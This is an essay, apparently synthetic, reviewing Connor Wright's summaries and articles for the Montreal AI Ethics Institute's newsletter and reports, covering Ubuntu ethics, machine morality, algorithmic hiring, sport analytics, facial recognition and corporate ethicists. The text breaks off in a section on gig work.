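# Connor Wright's Writing for The AI Ethics Brief of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute

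## The newsletter, its readers and Wright's part in it

Connor Wright writes and edits for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI), a non-profit organisation that explains the social effects of artificial intelligence to the public. He began there in 2020 as a philosophy student summarising academic papers, and by 2025 he was the institute's Director of Partnerships and an editor of its long periodical survey, the State of AI Ethics Report. Much of this work reached readers through The AI Ethics Brief (the Brief), the institute's free email newsletter. The Brief covers research and news on topics such as bias in automated decisions, surveillance, AI at work and laws governing AI.

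### What the institute means by literacy

Abhishek Gupta and Renjie Butalid founded the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI) in 2018. Gupta, who died in 2024, was its principal researcher and for some years also a machine learning engineer at Microsoft. The institute describes its purpose as "democratizing AI ethics literacy" because, according to its *About* page, "civic competence is the foundation of change". Citizens, policymakers and industry leaders who understand what AI does to society can push for better uses of it.

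Literacy in this sense means knowing enough to question a system, answer a government consultation, or raise a worry at work. It has little to do with programming. In the founder's note to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021), Gupta likewise asks people inside and outside the industry to question the technology around them by looking at its effects on society. The institute still called itself a "research institute" in its *The State of AI Ethics October 2020* (2020), but by the spring of 2021 it had dropped the word "research" and taken up the slogan about literacy.

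The newsletter is the most regular part of this effort. The institute also keeps a plain-language dictionary of AI terms, runs study groups and responds to public consultations.

### From a reading list to a theme

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *AI Ethics #10*, an early issue of the newsletter from May 2020, opens with a list of the week's contents and an invitation to join one of five study groups. The groups covered disinformation, privacy, labour, machine learning security and complex systems.

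The newsletter then summarises two research papers at some length. In the first, Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt complain that machine learning papers use words with several meanings, borrow everyday terms that make systems sound more capable than they are, and escape criticism for weak arguments when their results look good. The second, by Hutchinson and colleagues, examines how language software processes phrases about disability. A moderation tool may score a harmless sentence as toxic because it mentions a disability, and so remove posts in which disabled people discuss their own lives. Both summaries end with a link to a longer version on the institute's website. A third entry, on privacy and security, gives only the paper's title, its authors and the name of the summariser, Victoria Heath of Creative Commons.

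Six notes on articles follow, each two to four paragraphs long. Their subjects include Facebook's work on detecting hate speech, the long history of attempts to read criminality in faces, and software that runs background checks on gig workers. The edition closes with an older blog post on robots and copyright, a guest post on pandemic research, the dates of two online consultations about a European Commission white paper, and a recommendation of Jack Clark's newsletter, Import AI.

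At the top of the edition, the institute promises summaries of papers together with "our thoughts on how it links with other work", but in practice it mixes the two. For example, the note on a Vox article about "truth decay", the loss of agreement on basic facts, includes the remark that the pandemic was the worst time to lose trust in experts. A reader cannot tell whether this was the view of the Vox writer, the institute, or both. The ambiguity matters little in a news note, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what a particular contributor believed.

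Later editions separated comment from summary. By the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *AI Ethics Brief #107*, every note on an article had three labelled parts: "What happened", "Why it matters" and "Between the lines". The note on red teams, groups of staff who try to break their own company's AI systems, describes the practice at Microsoft and Google, then explains the danger of hacked medical devices and power grids, and finally gives the writer's own view of the field. The separation was never complete, and in *AI Ethics Brief #141*, from early 2024, the "Between the lines" part of a note on the European Union's AI Act mostly continues the summary.

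Edition 141 also includes practical advice. A reader, A.M., asks how to bring up responsible AI at work when it isn't part of their job. The institute suggests sharing one article a week with the team, adding a short list of ethical questions to an existing design review, and proposing a session with an outside expert. Another segment describes steps an AI developer could take on copyright, with a warning that such plans usually fail within months without dedicated staff and money.

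The newsletter's titles also changed. In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Sitemap* for 2023, they are lists of topics. Edition 137's title begins with "RAI-by-design taxonomy for FMs", which is hard to understand without knowing that RAI stands for responsible AI and FM for foundation model. Themes replaced the lists in the spring of 2025. Edition 162 was titled "Beyond the Prompt", and edition 175, later that year, was titled "When Consultation Becomes Theatre".

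By 2026 editions were very often about who decides. The archive pages of *The AI Ethics Brief* for that summer include "Who Builds, Who Depends, Who Decides", from July, and a June edition introduced with the question of who holds power over AI "and who can refuse it". Edition 202, "Delegated by Default", published on 27 October 2026, covers AI agents that act for people and a national council that advises on their behalf, and the editors ask "who gets a say in either". The week's papers and articles set the contents of an edition in 2020, whereas the 2026 editions start from a concern about power, which makes the unnamed editors' judgement much more visible.

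### Frequency, money and readers

The Brief began as a weekly, and the institute now sends it every two weeks. Only sixteen editions came out in 2024, although edition 141, from that year, still offered a summary "every week". The last edition of 2023 was number 138, and the first listed for 2025 in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Sitemap* was number 155. In 2025 there were 24 numbered editions and two special ones. The five editions of September and October 2026 came out every second Tuesday. That fits the newsletter's own description of its schedule, which is quoted in Reletter's *The AI Ethics Brief*, an entry in a commercial directory of newsletters, but the Brief is still listed there as weekly.

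The Brief is free to read. Edition 107 invited readers to subscribe for as little as $5 a month under what the institute called a "Wikipedia-style tipping model", in which those who can afford it pay and everyone gets the same text. The arrangement was still in place in November 2026, when Butalid and Wright (2026), in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 8)*, thanked paid subscribers for keeping the Brief free. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute says that because it has income from donations and sponsored content, it need not chase clicks and can publish "unsexy content like summaries of research papers". It also invites corporate sponsorship, which is relevant because the newsletter passes judgement on companies.

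The institute has published two different figures for the newsletter's readership. The About page lists more than 15,000 subscribers, while the institute's social media profile listed more than 20,000 in November 2025. The lower figure may be older, since the page has no date beyond a 2025 copyright line. The profile may also count people differently. The safest estimate is a readership of 15,000 to 20,000 in 2025.

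The institute writes for people without technical training. It promises them no clickbait headlines, no tracking software and nothing "longer than it needs to be", and it advertises its dictionary as needing no prior knowledge. The short labelled parts of the later article notes suit that aim, as do the questions from readers. The early editions often fell short of it. The note on hate speech in edition 10 barely explains "focal loss" and "gradient blending", two techniques for training a model, and edition 107 had an estimated reading time of 37 minutes. Most people probably skimmed the overview and picked out two or three items.

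In a foreword to the October 2020 report, Danit Gal, then a technology adviser at the United Nations, praised the institute's reports for lowering the "AI ethics literacy threshold" and for being free, but found them, like most work in the field, "mostly Western-focused and facing". The same report included a summary of Sabelo Mhlambi's paper on Ubuntu, a southern African ethical tradition that holds that a person is a person through other persons. Wright had summarised that paper for the institute's website three months earlier.

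### Wright's roles

That summary, *Research summary* (Wright, 2020), is dated 18 July 2020, and its byline describes Wright as a third-year philosophy student at the University of Exeter. By October 2020 the institute's team list included Wright as a researcher. Volume 4 of the State of AI Ethics Report, from April 2021, lists Wright as Partnerships Manager and includes three of Wright's summaries, on AI in sport, on privacy and big data, and on governance by algorithms. Wright still had that title in November 2021, in the byline of *Ubuntu's Implications for Philosophical Ethics* (Wright, 2021), a summary of a talk by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, and later in edition 141 of the Brief.

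Wright later became an editor of the State of AI Ethics Report, which had appeared every few months from June 2020 but stopped after Volume 6 in February 2022. The report returned in November 2025, when the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report Volume 7* named Wright, by then Director of Partnerships, among its editors. Wright and Butalid were the two editors of Volume 8, dated 10 November 2026. AIhub's *State of AI Ethics 2026 report released* (2026), a notice on an independent AI news site, reports 91 contributors to that volume, from researchers to public servants.

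In 2020, Wright was a student explaining one paper at a time to readers who would not read the original. In 2026, Wright was an editor who shared responsibility for a volume of other people's arguments on surveillance, military AI, labour, data centres and much else. Butalid and Wright state in a disclaimer that the views in Volume 8 belong to the individual contributors. Wright is one of them, but editing the other chapters does not make the opinions in them Wright's.

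### Who wrote what

The institute has not always named the writers of its research summaries. The Ubuntu summary appeared on its website in July 2020 under Wright's byline. In the October 2020 report, neither the summary of the same paper nor any other research summary has a writer's name, and there is only a general note that the texts combine summary with "insights from the research staff". By Volume 4, the institute listed the writer of each research summary in the table of contents and credited all the notes on news articles to Gupta.

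The Brief mixes signed and unsigned text. Edition 107 includes "Connor's review" of a talk by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, so that item is clearly Wright's. The only clue to who wrote the same edition's unsigned note on red teams is that its writer calls Microsoft "my former employer", which points to Gupta.

Most recent editions offer no such clue to who wrote them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute posts them on its website under the author name "MAIEI", but its columns name their writers. For example, Ogadinma Enwereazu, a doctoral student, signed a piece on Colorado's deepfakes law that went up the day before edition 162. In November 2026, the institute's home page had signed policy columns between unsigned editions. Reletter lists Butalid, Wright, Ismael Kherroubi Garcia and the institute itself as the Brief's authors, but does not match any of them to an edition. It is therefore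 unclear how much of the unsigned commentary Wright drafted.

Only the pieces that Wright signed can therefore count as evidence of Wright's views. Unsigned commentary gives the position of the institute, and although Wright has held a senior role there, we can only guess whether Wright agrees with any given point. Even in a signed research summary, the argument belongs first to the paper's author or the speaker at the talk. Wright contributes the comments, such as a doubt, an example from elsewhere, or a judgement about what the argument leaves out. When Wright restates a claim without comment, the summary is evidence of little more than that Wright thought the claim worth a reader's time.

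## Ubuntu and the limits of machine morality, 2020 to 2022

Three of the research summaries that Wright signed between 2020 and 2022 are about moral philosophy. Two cover Ubuntu, and the third covers attempts to teach machines right from wrong. According to a biographical note in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, Wright's main passion is Ubuntu and AI, an interest that comes from growing up in South Africa. The institute reprinted one of the Ubuntu summaries in a chapter called "Outside the boxes", which Gupta introduced as a home for "eclectic developments in the field".

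### Reason or relationships

In July 2020, Wright summarised a paper by Sabelo Mhlambi, who was a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard's Carr Center from 2018 to 2020. According to *Can an Ancient African Philosophy Save Us from AI Bias?*, a Boston University notice for a talk, Mhlambi traces the biases of AI systems to Europe's colonial expansion.

The argument starts from the question of what makes a human being a person. The traditional Western answer is reason, and Mhlambi writes in an abstract reproduced in The Living Library's *From Rationality to Relationality* that the development of AI "has depended on" this answer. If reason is the measure, a machine that reasons well begins to look like a person. In *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion discourse*, Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard (2022) adopt Mhlambi's point that the same measure excludes people who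 supposedly fall short of it.

Mhlambi replaces reason with relationships as the basis of personhood. Wright explains that in Ubuntu, people become persons by serving their community. This process lasts all their lives, so they can lose their personhood and regain it. Personhood rests on three pillars: social progress, social harmony and human dignity. Someone who damages any of these is still biologically human but is no longer a person in the moral sense.

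Mhlambi agrees with the usual complaint that companies intrude on people's privacy when they collect data, but adds that surveillance also cuts people off from the communities that make them persons. Predictive policing, for example, reduces a resident to a set of data points, and Wright reports that this weakens both the resident and the community. Mhlambi also compares the search for new data to colonialism, since companies justify taking data in the name of computing, much as colonisers in southern Africa justified what they took in the name of progress.

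Automated decisions come under the same criticism. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), Mhlambi argues that the harms of such systems are violations of relational personhood. Marginalised groups suffer most, partly because technology companies employ few people who understand their lives. The remedy is to involve those groups in building AI. In an interview with David Weinberger, quoted in the Center's *Q&A*, Mhlambi accepted that seeking fairness and consensus would slow the work down, but said that the focus should be on the dignity of everyone the AI affects.

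Nearly all of this is Mhlambi's argument. Wright's own view appears only in the last paragraph, which ends by saying it is "time to embrace the Ntu part of Ubuntu". In Mhlambi's account, *Ntu* suggests a continuous becoming. Wright was clearly convinced and raised no objection. His translation of the Ubuntu maxim, "a person is a person", mistakenly leaves out "through other persons", the half that the argument depends on.

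Wright also writes that AI itself might count as a person if it served its community well. It is unclear whether this was Mhlambi's idea or Wright's interpretation, and it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the theory. In *Ubuntu, generative AI and machine-mediated relationships in South Africa*, Naidoo (2026) describes chatbots as machines that "simulate but do not share in human social life". If that is right, a chatbot may be useful to a community without being a member of it.

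### A loan application

A bank loan illustrates the difference between the two views. Suppose a woman applies for one to open a shop, and an algorithm turns her down because of her income, her repayment record and the district where she lives. Someone who starts from the individual will ask whether she agreed to the use of her data, whether the data were correct, whether the bank treats similar applicants alike, and whether she can appeal. If every answer is yes, then on this view she has no complaint.

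Someone who starts from relationships asks further questions. The algorithm learned from the records of thousands of other people, many of them her neighbours, so her consent alone could not settle whether the bank used the data properly. The refusal also affects the people she would have employed. If the algorithm gives the whole district lower scores, shops close, residents grow poorer, and the next year's data make the district look riskier. Some residents may be missing from the data entirely. Gwagwa and colleagues distinguish between people in no database, people only partly covered, and people who are covered but have too little money to interest a company or a government.

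Correcting one applicant's file does not help the district's other residents. On the relational view, the bank should also change how it scores the district and give residents some say in it.

The two views often agree. An individualist can also object to using the district, because that means judging the woman by her neighbours. The views disagree when the score is accurate, the consent is real and the procedure is correct, but the district still ends up without credit.

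### Metz's search for a single principle

Wright's first summary left open which relationships are worth having, given that gangs are close-knit too. In November 2021, Wright summarised a talk by Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher who has taught at the University of Johannesburg and has a precise answer to this question.

Metz wants Ubuntu to explain what lying, kidnapping and breaking promises have in common that makes them wrong, which is a general question in ethics rather than one about computers. Philosophers have looked for a single underlying principle for more than 400 years. Such a principle would reduce our many duties to one and might help settle disputes over abortion or the death penalty. Utilitarians hold that wrong acts make people's lives go worse, while Kantians, the followers of Immanuel Kant, hold that they degrade people's ability to choose for themselves. Metz offers Ubuntu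 as another candidate.

In Wright's account, Metz's principle is that an act is wrong if and only if it fails to honour those who can take part in communal relationships. These relationships combine identity with solidarity. Identity means thinking of one another as "we" and acting together, while solidarity means caring how other people's lives go and helping them for their own sake. Either can exist alone. In *Ubuntu as a moral theory and human rights in South Africa*, Metz (2011) describes workers and managers who see themselves as one firm but do not work for each other's sake. An anonymous donor shows solidarity without identity. Metz thinks morality requires both, and likens the combination to friendship.

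Wright found two of the talk's examples most interesting. The first is about poverty. Most people think it unjust for the very rich to ignore those who are poor through no fault of their own. A utilitarian would explain this by the suffering of the poor, and a Kantian by their lack of choices. Metz thinks poverty is unjust because it leaves people with nothing to give to others. The second is a choice between saving your mother and saving a young stranger. Ubuntu favours the mother because of the long relationship between parent and child, whereas a Kantian might toss a coin.

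The rescue case shows why the theory is hard to apply to institutions. Metz gives priority to people one already has ties with, which is admirable in a son or daughter, but a loan officer who did the same would be corrupt. Wright does not discuss this problem, and the summary never mentions AI.

Wright's comment, under the heading "Between the lines", is more measured than the 2020 appeal. Wright praises Metz for not trying to "force Ubuntu down our throats", complains that Western discussions tend to follow "a well-worn path", and concludes that an Ubuntu perspective is worth considering and beneficial. Calling it beneficial goes further than Metz did, since Wright says Metz did not set out in the talk to prove Ubuntu better than its rivals.

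### Why copying people might not be enough

Wright (2022), in *A Lesson From AI*, turned from what morality is to whether a machine could learn it. The piece summarizes a March 2022 paper of the same title by Gonzalo Génova, Valentín Moreno Pelayo and M. Rosario González Martín.

The paper begins with the Turing test, an "imitation game" that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to decide whether a machine can think. A judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell them apart. Success therefore depends on good imitation, and the three authors ask whether the same could be true of ethics.

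Engineers have tried two approaches to machine morality. In "programmed ethics" they write the rules in advance, which works only if they already know the right answer in every case. In "learned ethics" the machine finds patterns in people's answers. The best-known source of these answers is the Moral Machine, a website run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology where visitors decide whom a driverless car should hit when it cannot avoid everyone. Millions of people from 233 countries and territories took part.

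A car trained on their answers would do what most people prefer, and most people may be prejudiced. The authors point out that bias against a minority is wrong even when the majority shares it, so counting opinions cannot supply the standard for judging bias. They also ask whether sadists should take part in the survey, since researchers who exclude them have made a moral judgement before training begins. They object that the only reason available for a trained system's choice is its success rate, which is not good enough when lives depend on it.

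This is a strong case against treating a survey as a moral authority, but it does not prove that a machine could never judge well. Children also begin by copying and later learn to criticise what they copied, so the argument counts only against a machine that stops at copying. The authors also admit that they have no short answer to how anyone knows what is right if the majority does not decide it. Génova (2023) argued in a later paper that reasoning about values is "beyond numbers".

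Wright explains the point about majorities well but blurs two others. Wright presents learned ethics as an improvement on rigid rules, whereas the paper sees little difference, because either way a program treats people as cases and applies rules to them. The paper also calls morality "descriptive", meaning a record of social customs, but Wright writes "prescriptive", which is close to the opposite.

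Wright's own comment is that "programmed ethics" sounds almost like an oxymoron, since no neat set of rules works every time. Wright adds that machines still depend on people, since we ask humans to recognise faces before we teach an algorithm to do it. The point about rules is the stronger of the two. The second point shows that machines learn from examples people supply, but not whether they can surpass those people.

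Three days earlier, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute had published another summary by Wright, this one of a paper by Maya Indira Ganesh and Emanuel Moss on resistance and refusal as responses to algorithmic harm. Its subject is closer to politics than to moral theory.

### Is Ubuntu too vague to guide design?

Wright does not test the theory against its critics' objections in either Ubuntu summary. Critics most often complain that it is vague. Metz quotes a South African commentator who joked that its meaning in law "depends on what a judge had for breakfast".

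Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, applies the complaint to AI. A developer cannot work out what to build from the idea that a person is a person through others, and Yilma finds the usual lists of Ubuntu values, such as solidarity, harmony and hospitality, too generic to help. Yilma also read the national AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda, and found ideas close to Ubuntu only in Benin's, which does not use the word. This is weak evidence about a tradition from southern Africa, since none of the five countries is on the southern African mainland. Yilma also found no trace of Ubuntu in a continental AI blueprint, which is more telling because South Africa led the work on it.

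Gwagwa and colleagues propose a more modest role for Ubuntu. They would keep the principles that most AI guidelines share, such as transparency, justice and privacy, and use Ubuntu to apply them in places whose people had no part in writing them. They cite a survey showing that guidelines list the same principles but that interpretations of them differ widely. Vagueness is therefore a problem for the whole field, though knowing this does little to help the developer. They leave open whether Ubuntu should replace existing values or reinforce them.

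Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025), an essay that the University of Cape Town republished, concedes much of the complaint, saying that scholars often describe a problem with AI, offer Ubuntu as the alternative, and stop there. Nyamnjoh's seminar abstract *Ubuntu in AI Ethics* (2025) likewise warns that uncritical use risks tokenism. Wright's 2020 summary fits the pattern, as it closes with the hope of immersing AI in the "inter-connected human ecosystem", which would not show a developer where to begin.

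But the essay also finds Ubuntu useful in some areas, above all privacy. If data about one person reveal things about others, individual consent cannot justify collecting the data. Some scholars therefore propose a data commons, a shared resource that the people concerned govern together. Metz's two terms can also be applied to the loan. Identity suggests that borrowers should help set the lending rules, and solidarity rules out a product that makes its money when borrowers default. Neither determines how much extra risk the bank should accept for the sake of a poor district, so Yilma's complaint still applies to quantitative decisions.

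### Can it protect one person against the group?

The other, more serious objection is that Ubuntu tends to stress duties more than rights, as Yilma observes. Danny Frank-Siegel, in a summary of a different paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, noted a tension between Ubuntu and the United Nations' idea of human rights. The danger is plain in Wright's 2020 account, though he doesn't mention it there. If people can lose their personhood by harming the community, a hostile community could declare that a dissident or an outcast has lost it. A lender could also misuse the idea that a person is a person through other persons to justify scoring applicants by their friends.

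Metz has a good reply, which Wright's summaries leave out. He argues that people have dignity because they are *capable* of communal relationships, and they keep that capacity even when they behave badly or nobody likes them. Violating someone's human rights means severely degrading that capacity. For him, community is a standard for judging what the majority wants, which is what Génova and the other critics of the Moral Machine were looking for. Metz can also condemn the lender, because lowering people's credit scores for having poorer friends gives them a reason to drop those friends.

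South African judges have interpreted Ubuntu similarly. The Constitutional Court called it the "underlying motif of the Bill of Rights", although Yilma points out that the word does not appear in the final constitution. Gwagwa and colleagues draw on a related idea, relational autonomy, in which the community helps its members choose their own plans in life. But they also write that individuals must "subject themselves to their community" to qualify as persons, which is what worries the critics.

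Metz's reply works in theory, but in practice someone has to speak for the community. Afrika Techno Policy reports a feminist critique by Mensah and van Wynsberghe, who argue that patriarchal readings of Ubuntu can keep women marginalized. They point out that the AI industry's mines and waste sites often displace or harm women who farm and care for families in rural areas. A company that consulted only village elders about such a site could report full consensus without speaking to the women who would lose their land.

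## Companies, work and education, 2021 to 2024

Wright also wrote a series of pieces, most of them offering advice, on universities, recruitment, sport, facial recognition and gig work. Advice to companies has little force unless it names the people who must act and attaches some consequence to ignoring it, and Wright usually names the people without adding a consequence. The earliest pieces date from 2020, and the series seems to thin out after November 2022, the date of a panel summary listed on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Public Policy* page.

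### A university without fixed subjects

In *The Co-Designed Post-Pandemic University*, Gupta and Wright (2020) proposed a new way to run degree courses. The paper is dated 6 September 2020, but it cites web pages that they consulted in December 2021, when they posted it to a preprint server.

Gupta and Wright complain that universities teach fixed subjects that students forget after the course, while employers' needs keep changing. They want students to help choose what to study, which they call participatory learning. For example, a mathematics class might look at the algorithms in contact-tracing apps, and a philosophy class at the apps' effect on privacy. They also want continual learning, in which teachers keep revising the material and students go on learning throughout their careers. They admit that this would mean a lot of work for teachers, and suggest that universities may have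 to separate lecturers from researchers much more than they do now.

They would break each course into "micromodules" to make the revisions manageable. They compare a course to a machine with many small parts, any of which a teacher can replace without stopping the rest. Exams would follow industry standards.

The plan does not resolve the conflict over who decides. If employers' standards shape the exams, a student who cares about privacy has to hope that employers care about it too. Small, replaceable parts also suit topical material better than subjects such as calculus, where each step depends on the one before.

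The only evidence comes from the institute's own study groups. Participants read the material first, discussed it online and added to the syllabus themselves. Gupta and Wright call this an experiment, but they do not report how many people took part or what they learned, and they do not compare the groups with an ordinary class. The participants had chosen to join and were not working towards a degree. The groups show that people can learn this way if they want to, but they do not show that a university should reorganise itself.

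Gupta and Wright expect educators to make these changes. They write that universities that refuse would miss the "fresh start" that the pandemic offered, but nobody would hold them to account. The paper predates OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which soon gave universities a different reason to rethink their exams.

### Hiring by algorithm

A month after the date on that paper, Wright (2020) asked in *Is the Human Being Lost in the Hiring Process?* whether job applicants still had any control over automated recruitment. This is an original article, so the argument is Wright's own. Wright wrote it as a research intern at FairlyAI, a company that sold audits of automated decisions.

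The US Civil Rights Act protects job applicants from discrimination whether a person or a program makes the decision. Under a law Illinois passed in 2019, recruiters who use software to analyse video interviews must tell candidates about it, explain how it works, obtain their consent, and delete the video within 30 days if a candidate asks. Michigan and several cities ban discrimination based on weight, and some of the cities also ban discrimination based on height.

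Wright is mainly thinking of an algorithm that uses race or marital status directly. A program can also discriminate without using either, for instance by favouring postcodes where few Black people live. Wright treats the right to refuse video analysis as a crucial gain, but a candidate who badly needs the job may not feel free to refuse.

These laws bind employers, though Wright does not mention any penalties. Wright also advises companies to consider setting up a helpline for applicants' questions and to collect only the data a job requires, which will be less for an accountant than for a chief executive.

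The software in the article searched for keywords or analysed video. Recruiters have since begun to use language models to screen résumés. Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director's research named to top 10 stories in 2024* (2025) reports that the institute chose Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan's study of race and gender bias in such screening as one of its top stories of 2024. The Brief said the study might help bring about mandatory bias audits, which would be a much stronger remedy than a helpline.

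### Sport, and two international meetups

Wright (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence*, summarised a report by the accounting firm PwC on AI in sport. The institute posted the summary in January 2021 and reprinted it that April in Volume 4 of *The State of AI Ethics Report*.

Much of it describes benefits. Coaches can study a tennis player's racket speed or a racing car's fuel consumption during the contest. At Wimbledon in 2018, IBM's Watson software chose highlights by finding the moments when players showed the most emotion. But the PwC authors also worry that people are coming to matter less. They cite an estimate that the driver contributed 30% of a Formula One victory in 1980 and only 10% in 2014. Wright calls the figures startling, but they are weak evidence about AI because they compare the driver with the car and the team, and most of that period came before modern machine learning.

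A better point is that coaches may find it hard to disagree with the data, even though a tracking device can malfunction. The PwC authors suggest limiting what teams may use with a "technology cap" and having outsiders check their equipment. Wright's summary does not make clear who would set the cap or punish a team that broke it, although sports federations already have the power to do both. Wright ends by predicting more technology and hoping for fair competition. In 2025, Wimbledon replaced its line judges with the electronic system that Wright had described as helping them.

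Wright also helped to write up two online meetups that spring, and the opinions in both write-ups are largely those of the participants. *10 Takeaways from the State of AI Ethics in Canada & Spain* (Fancy and Wright, 2021) reports a proposal to base AI ethics on human rights, on the grounds that philosophers have failed for millennia to agree on an ethical system. Participants from Spain wanted to regulate "high impact" algorithms more strictly than others, while those in the Canadian discussion favoured rules across as many sectors as possible. Participants also thought that one ethics course in an engineering degree was not enough.

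*10 takeaways from our meetup on AI Ethics in the APAC Region* (Wright and Egan, 2021), published in May, covers two group discussions about Asia and the Pacific. Shannon Egan was an intern at the institute. One group discussed trust in government, which participants thought had helped South Korea use credit card records to trace Covid infections. They also thought Beijing was confident enough to shut down AI companies, while other governments in the region might not be. The other group discussed facial recognition. Amazon and Microsoft had stopped selling it to police, and IBM had left the business, but their customers could keep using what they had already bought. Participants also wondered whether the phrase "Responsible AI" on company websites was progress or marketing.

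Wright and Egan conclude that developers must find out where their systems could cause harm and reduce it. This is hard to reconcile with another takeaway, that developers at powerful American firms are unlikely to deal with forms of discrimination found in Asia, such as caste discrimination in India. If so, someone closer to the harm needs the authority to stop it. The recap is firmer about self-driving cars, calling for early safety standards and arguing that slow regulation of airlines led to many deaths. It also notes that the European Union's draft AI rules barely mentioned such cars.

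### "Welcome to AI"

*"Welcome to AI"; a talk given to the Montreal Integrity Network* (Wright, 2021) summarizes Wright's talk and is the fullest statement of Wright's approach to companies. Gupta recommended that newcomers start with it in Volume 6 of the State of AI Ethics Report.

Wright explains what AI is, describes how businesses use it, and introduces AI ethics through the problems that result rather than through a one-line definition. He tells the audience that AI is a loose term that covers far more than killer robots and may well apply to the phone in their hands.

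He then separates machine learning from deep learning, which is one kind of machine learning. In his example, a person building an ordinary machine learning system to recognise cats tells it to look for whiskers, while a deep learning system learns without being told that whiskers matter. This is a fair first explanation, but Wright adds that deep learning uses data without labels, which is often untrue. Many deep learning systems learn to detect features such as whiskers from photographs that people have already labelled "cat".

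Wright's business examples are chatbots and hiring. According to Wright, a good chatbot sounds natural without passing for a person, copes with slang and typing errors, and hands over quickly to a human when it fails. Wright had worked on chatbots that summer, when the institute held a workshop on them with the software company Salesforce. Salesforce's *The Triangle of Trust in Conversational Ethics and Design* (2021) credits Wright with a summary of ten insights from the workshop. Chatbots in 2026 rarely have difficulty with slang and typing errors, but the worry that people will mistake them for humans has grown. Wright's account of hiring describes how the hotel chain Hilton used software to schedule interviews for call-centre jobs, which saved staff from sending thousands of emails.

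One risk Wright raises is that companies may gather data without the consent of the people who produced it. Another is bias, which Wright defines as favouring or penalising groups on grounds that are not valid for the decision. For example, if police records contain more arrests of people of one race, a program trained on them will predict more crime by people of that race.

Wright defines fairness as a lack of correlation between a system's outputs and characteristics such as gender or race, and lists several ways to measure it, including equal error rates for each group. These standards can conflict. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 20 of the women are qualified. If a program wrongly rejects 10% of the qualified applicants and wrongly accepts 10% of the unqualified ones in both groups, its error rates are equal, but it accepts 50 men and only 26 women.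 A company therefore has to choose a standard and defend its choice, and Wright offers no guidance on which to choose.

The longest example is facial recognition. It works poorly in crowded scenes, and a system trained only on white men's faces will recognise only white men reliably. Refusing it is awkward, like refusing cookies on a website, and makes a person look like a nuisance. This view of consent is more realistic than the one in Wright's hiring article. Wright also fears that people will behave differently if they know someone is watching, and mentions the tracking of protesters in Myanmar.

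Wright also argues that questioning a machine's decision has come to seem almost like "malpractice", which extends the worry about coaches in the sports summary to everyone. He objects that a system can be accurate on average and still be wrong in a particular context. He had made a similar point in September 2020, noting in a summary of a British government body's paper that even an accurate system could be biased.

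Wright asks companies for "industry ethics", citing Amazon's pause in selling facial recognition to police and the decisions by IBM and Facebook to give the technology up. All three decisions were voluntary, so the companies could reverse them. Facebook's owner, Meta, began testing facial recognition again in 2024, this time to detect scam advertisements that use celebrities' faces. The talk also lists laws, including the Illinois video law and a Californian law on bots, but does not explain how they are enforced.

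The 2020 summary had a stronger example, in which outsiders forced an organisation to answer for its actions. The civil liberties group Liberty challenged South Wales Police over facial recognition, and the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had used it unlawfully. Wright concluded that people could "call out governments and big corporations". The talk instead ends by comparing AI to a sword that people need training to use. Training may help a well-meaning manager, but it does not help the job applicant or protester on whom the AI is used.

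### The ethicist who says no

Wright says more about how companies should organise themselves in the introduction to "Analysis of the AI Ecosystem", a chapter in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's Volume 6 of February 2022. Senior managers should talk openly with the staff closest to a product, so that those staff can explain why they are building, for example, an automated hiring tool. Companies should also avoid the "broken part fallacy", the belief that replacing one faulty part will fix a problem the whole system produced. They should keep monitoring a product after its release, when they can still withdraw it.

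Wright adds that an AI ethicist may be the "only person saying no" to a profitable product. The idea comes from Olivia Gambelin's paper *Brave*, which Wright (2021) discusses. Gambelin argues that ethicists need courage because they may have to oppose everyone else in the room, and colleagues may blame them if the product is never released. Wright agrees "wholeheartedly" and recommends placing several ethicists throughout a company so that they notice problems sooner.

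Relying on five ethicists is better than relying on one, but not by much if the chief executive can overrule them. Wright does not propose giving them a binding veto, protection from dismissal or a regulator to report to. The advice also assumes a large employer. Ulrich (2026), in *TMU's Diversity Institute makes business case for responsible AI in HR*, reports that Canada's government wants the share of businesses using AI to rise from about 12% to 60% by 2034. Small and medium-sized firms make up more than 99% of the country's employers, and few of them could hire even one ethicist.

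The introduction contains little about who shapes AI research or whose values enter it. Wright observes that the people directing AI cannot know everyone's experience, and he wants the public to become "authors of the AI story", a phrase from a talk he gave in November 2020. He does not explain how the public's contributions would reach a laboratory, or why a laboratory would have to consider them.

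Gupta's summary in the chapter covers a study by Abeba Birhane and colleagues of 100 highly cited papers from two leading machine learning conferences. Most of the papers justified their work by its performance, its ability to handle new data or its links to earlier research. They rarely mentioned users' rights or possible harms, and a growing share had ties to large technology companies and elite universities. The preference for huge datasets also gives more power to whoever can afford to collect them.

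Wright summarized a paper by Devin Guillory on racism in the AI community. Black students often have less access to computers, less free time and fewer contacts who can recommend them for jobs, and admissions tests often put them at a disadvantage. Guillory wants academics to admit students with different kinds of application and to look at whom they mentor. Wright supports taking such risks. Here, at least, it is clear who must act. Academics control admissions and mentoring themselves, though a department that changes nothing faces no sanction.

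### Gig work and company promises

A month later, Wright (2022), in *Algorithmic Domination in the Gig Economy*, summarised a paper by James Muldoon and Paul Raekstad that casts doubt on voluntary action by companies. Muldoon and Raekstad study drivers and couriers who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. They draw on republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy which holds that people are unfree whenever someone has unchecked power over them, even if that person treats them kindly.

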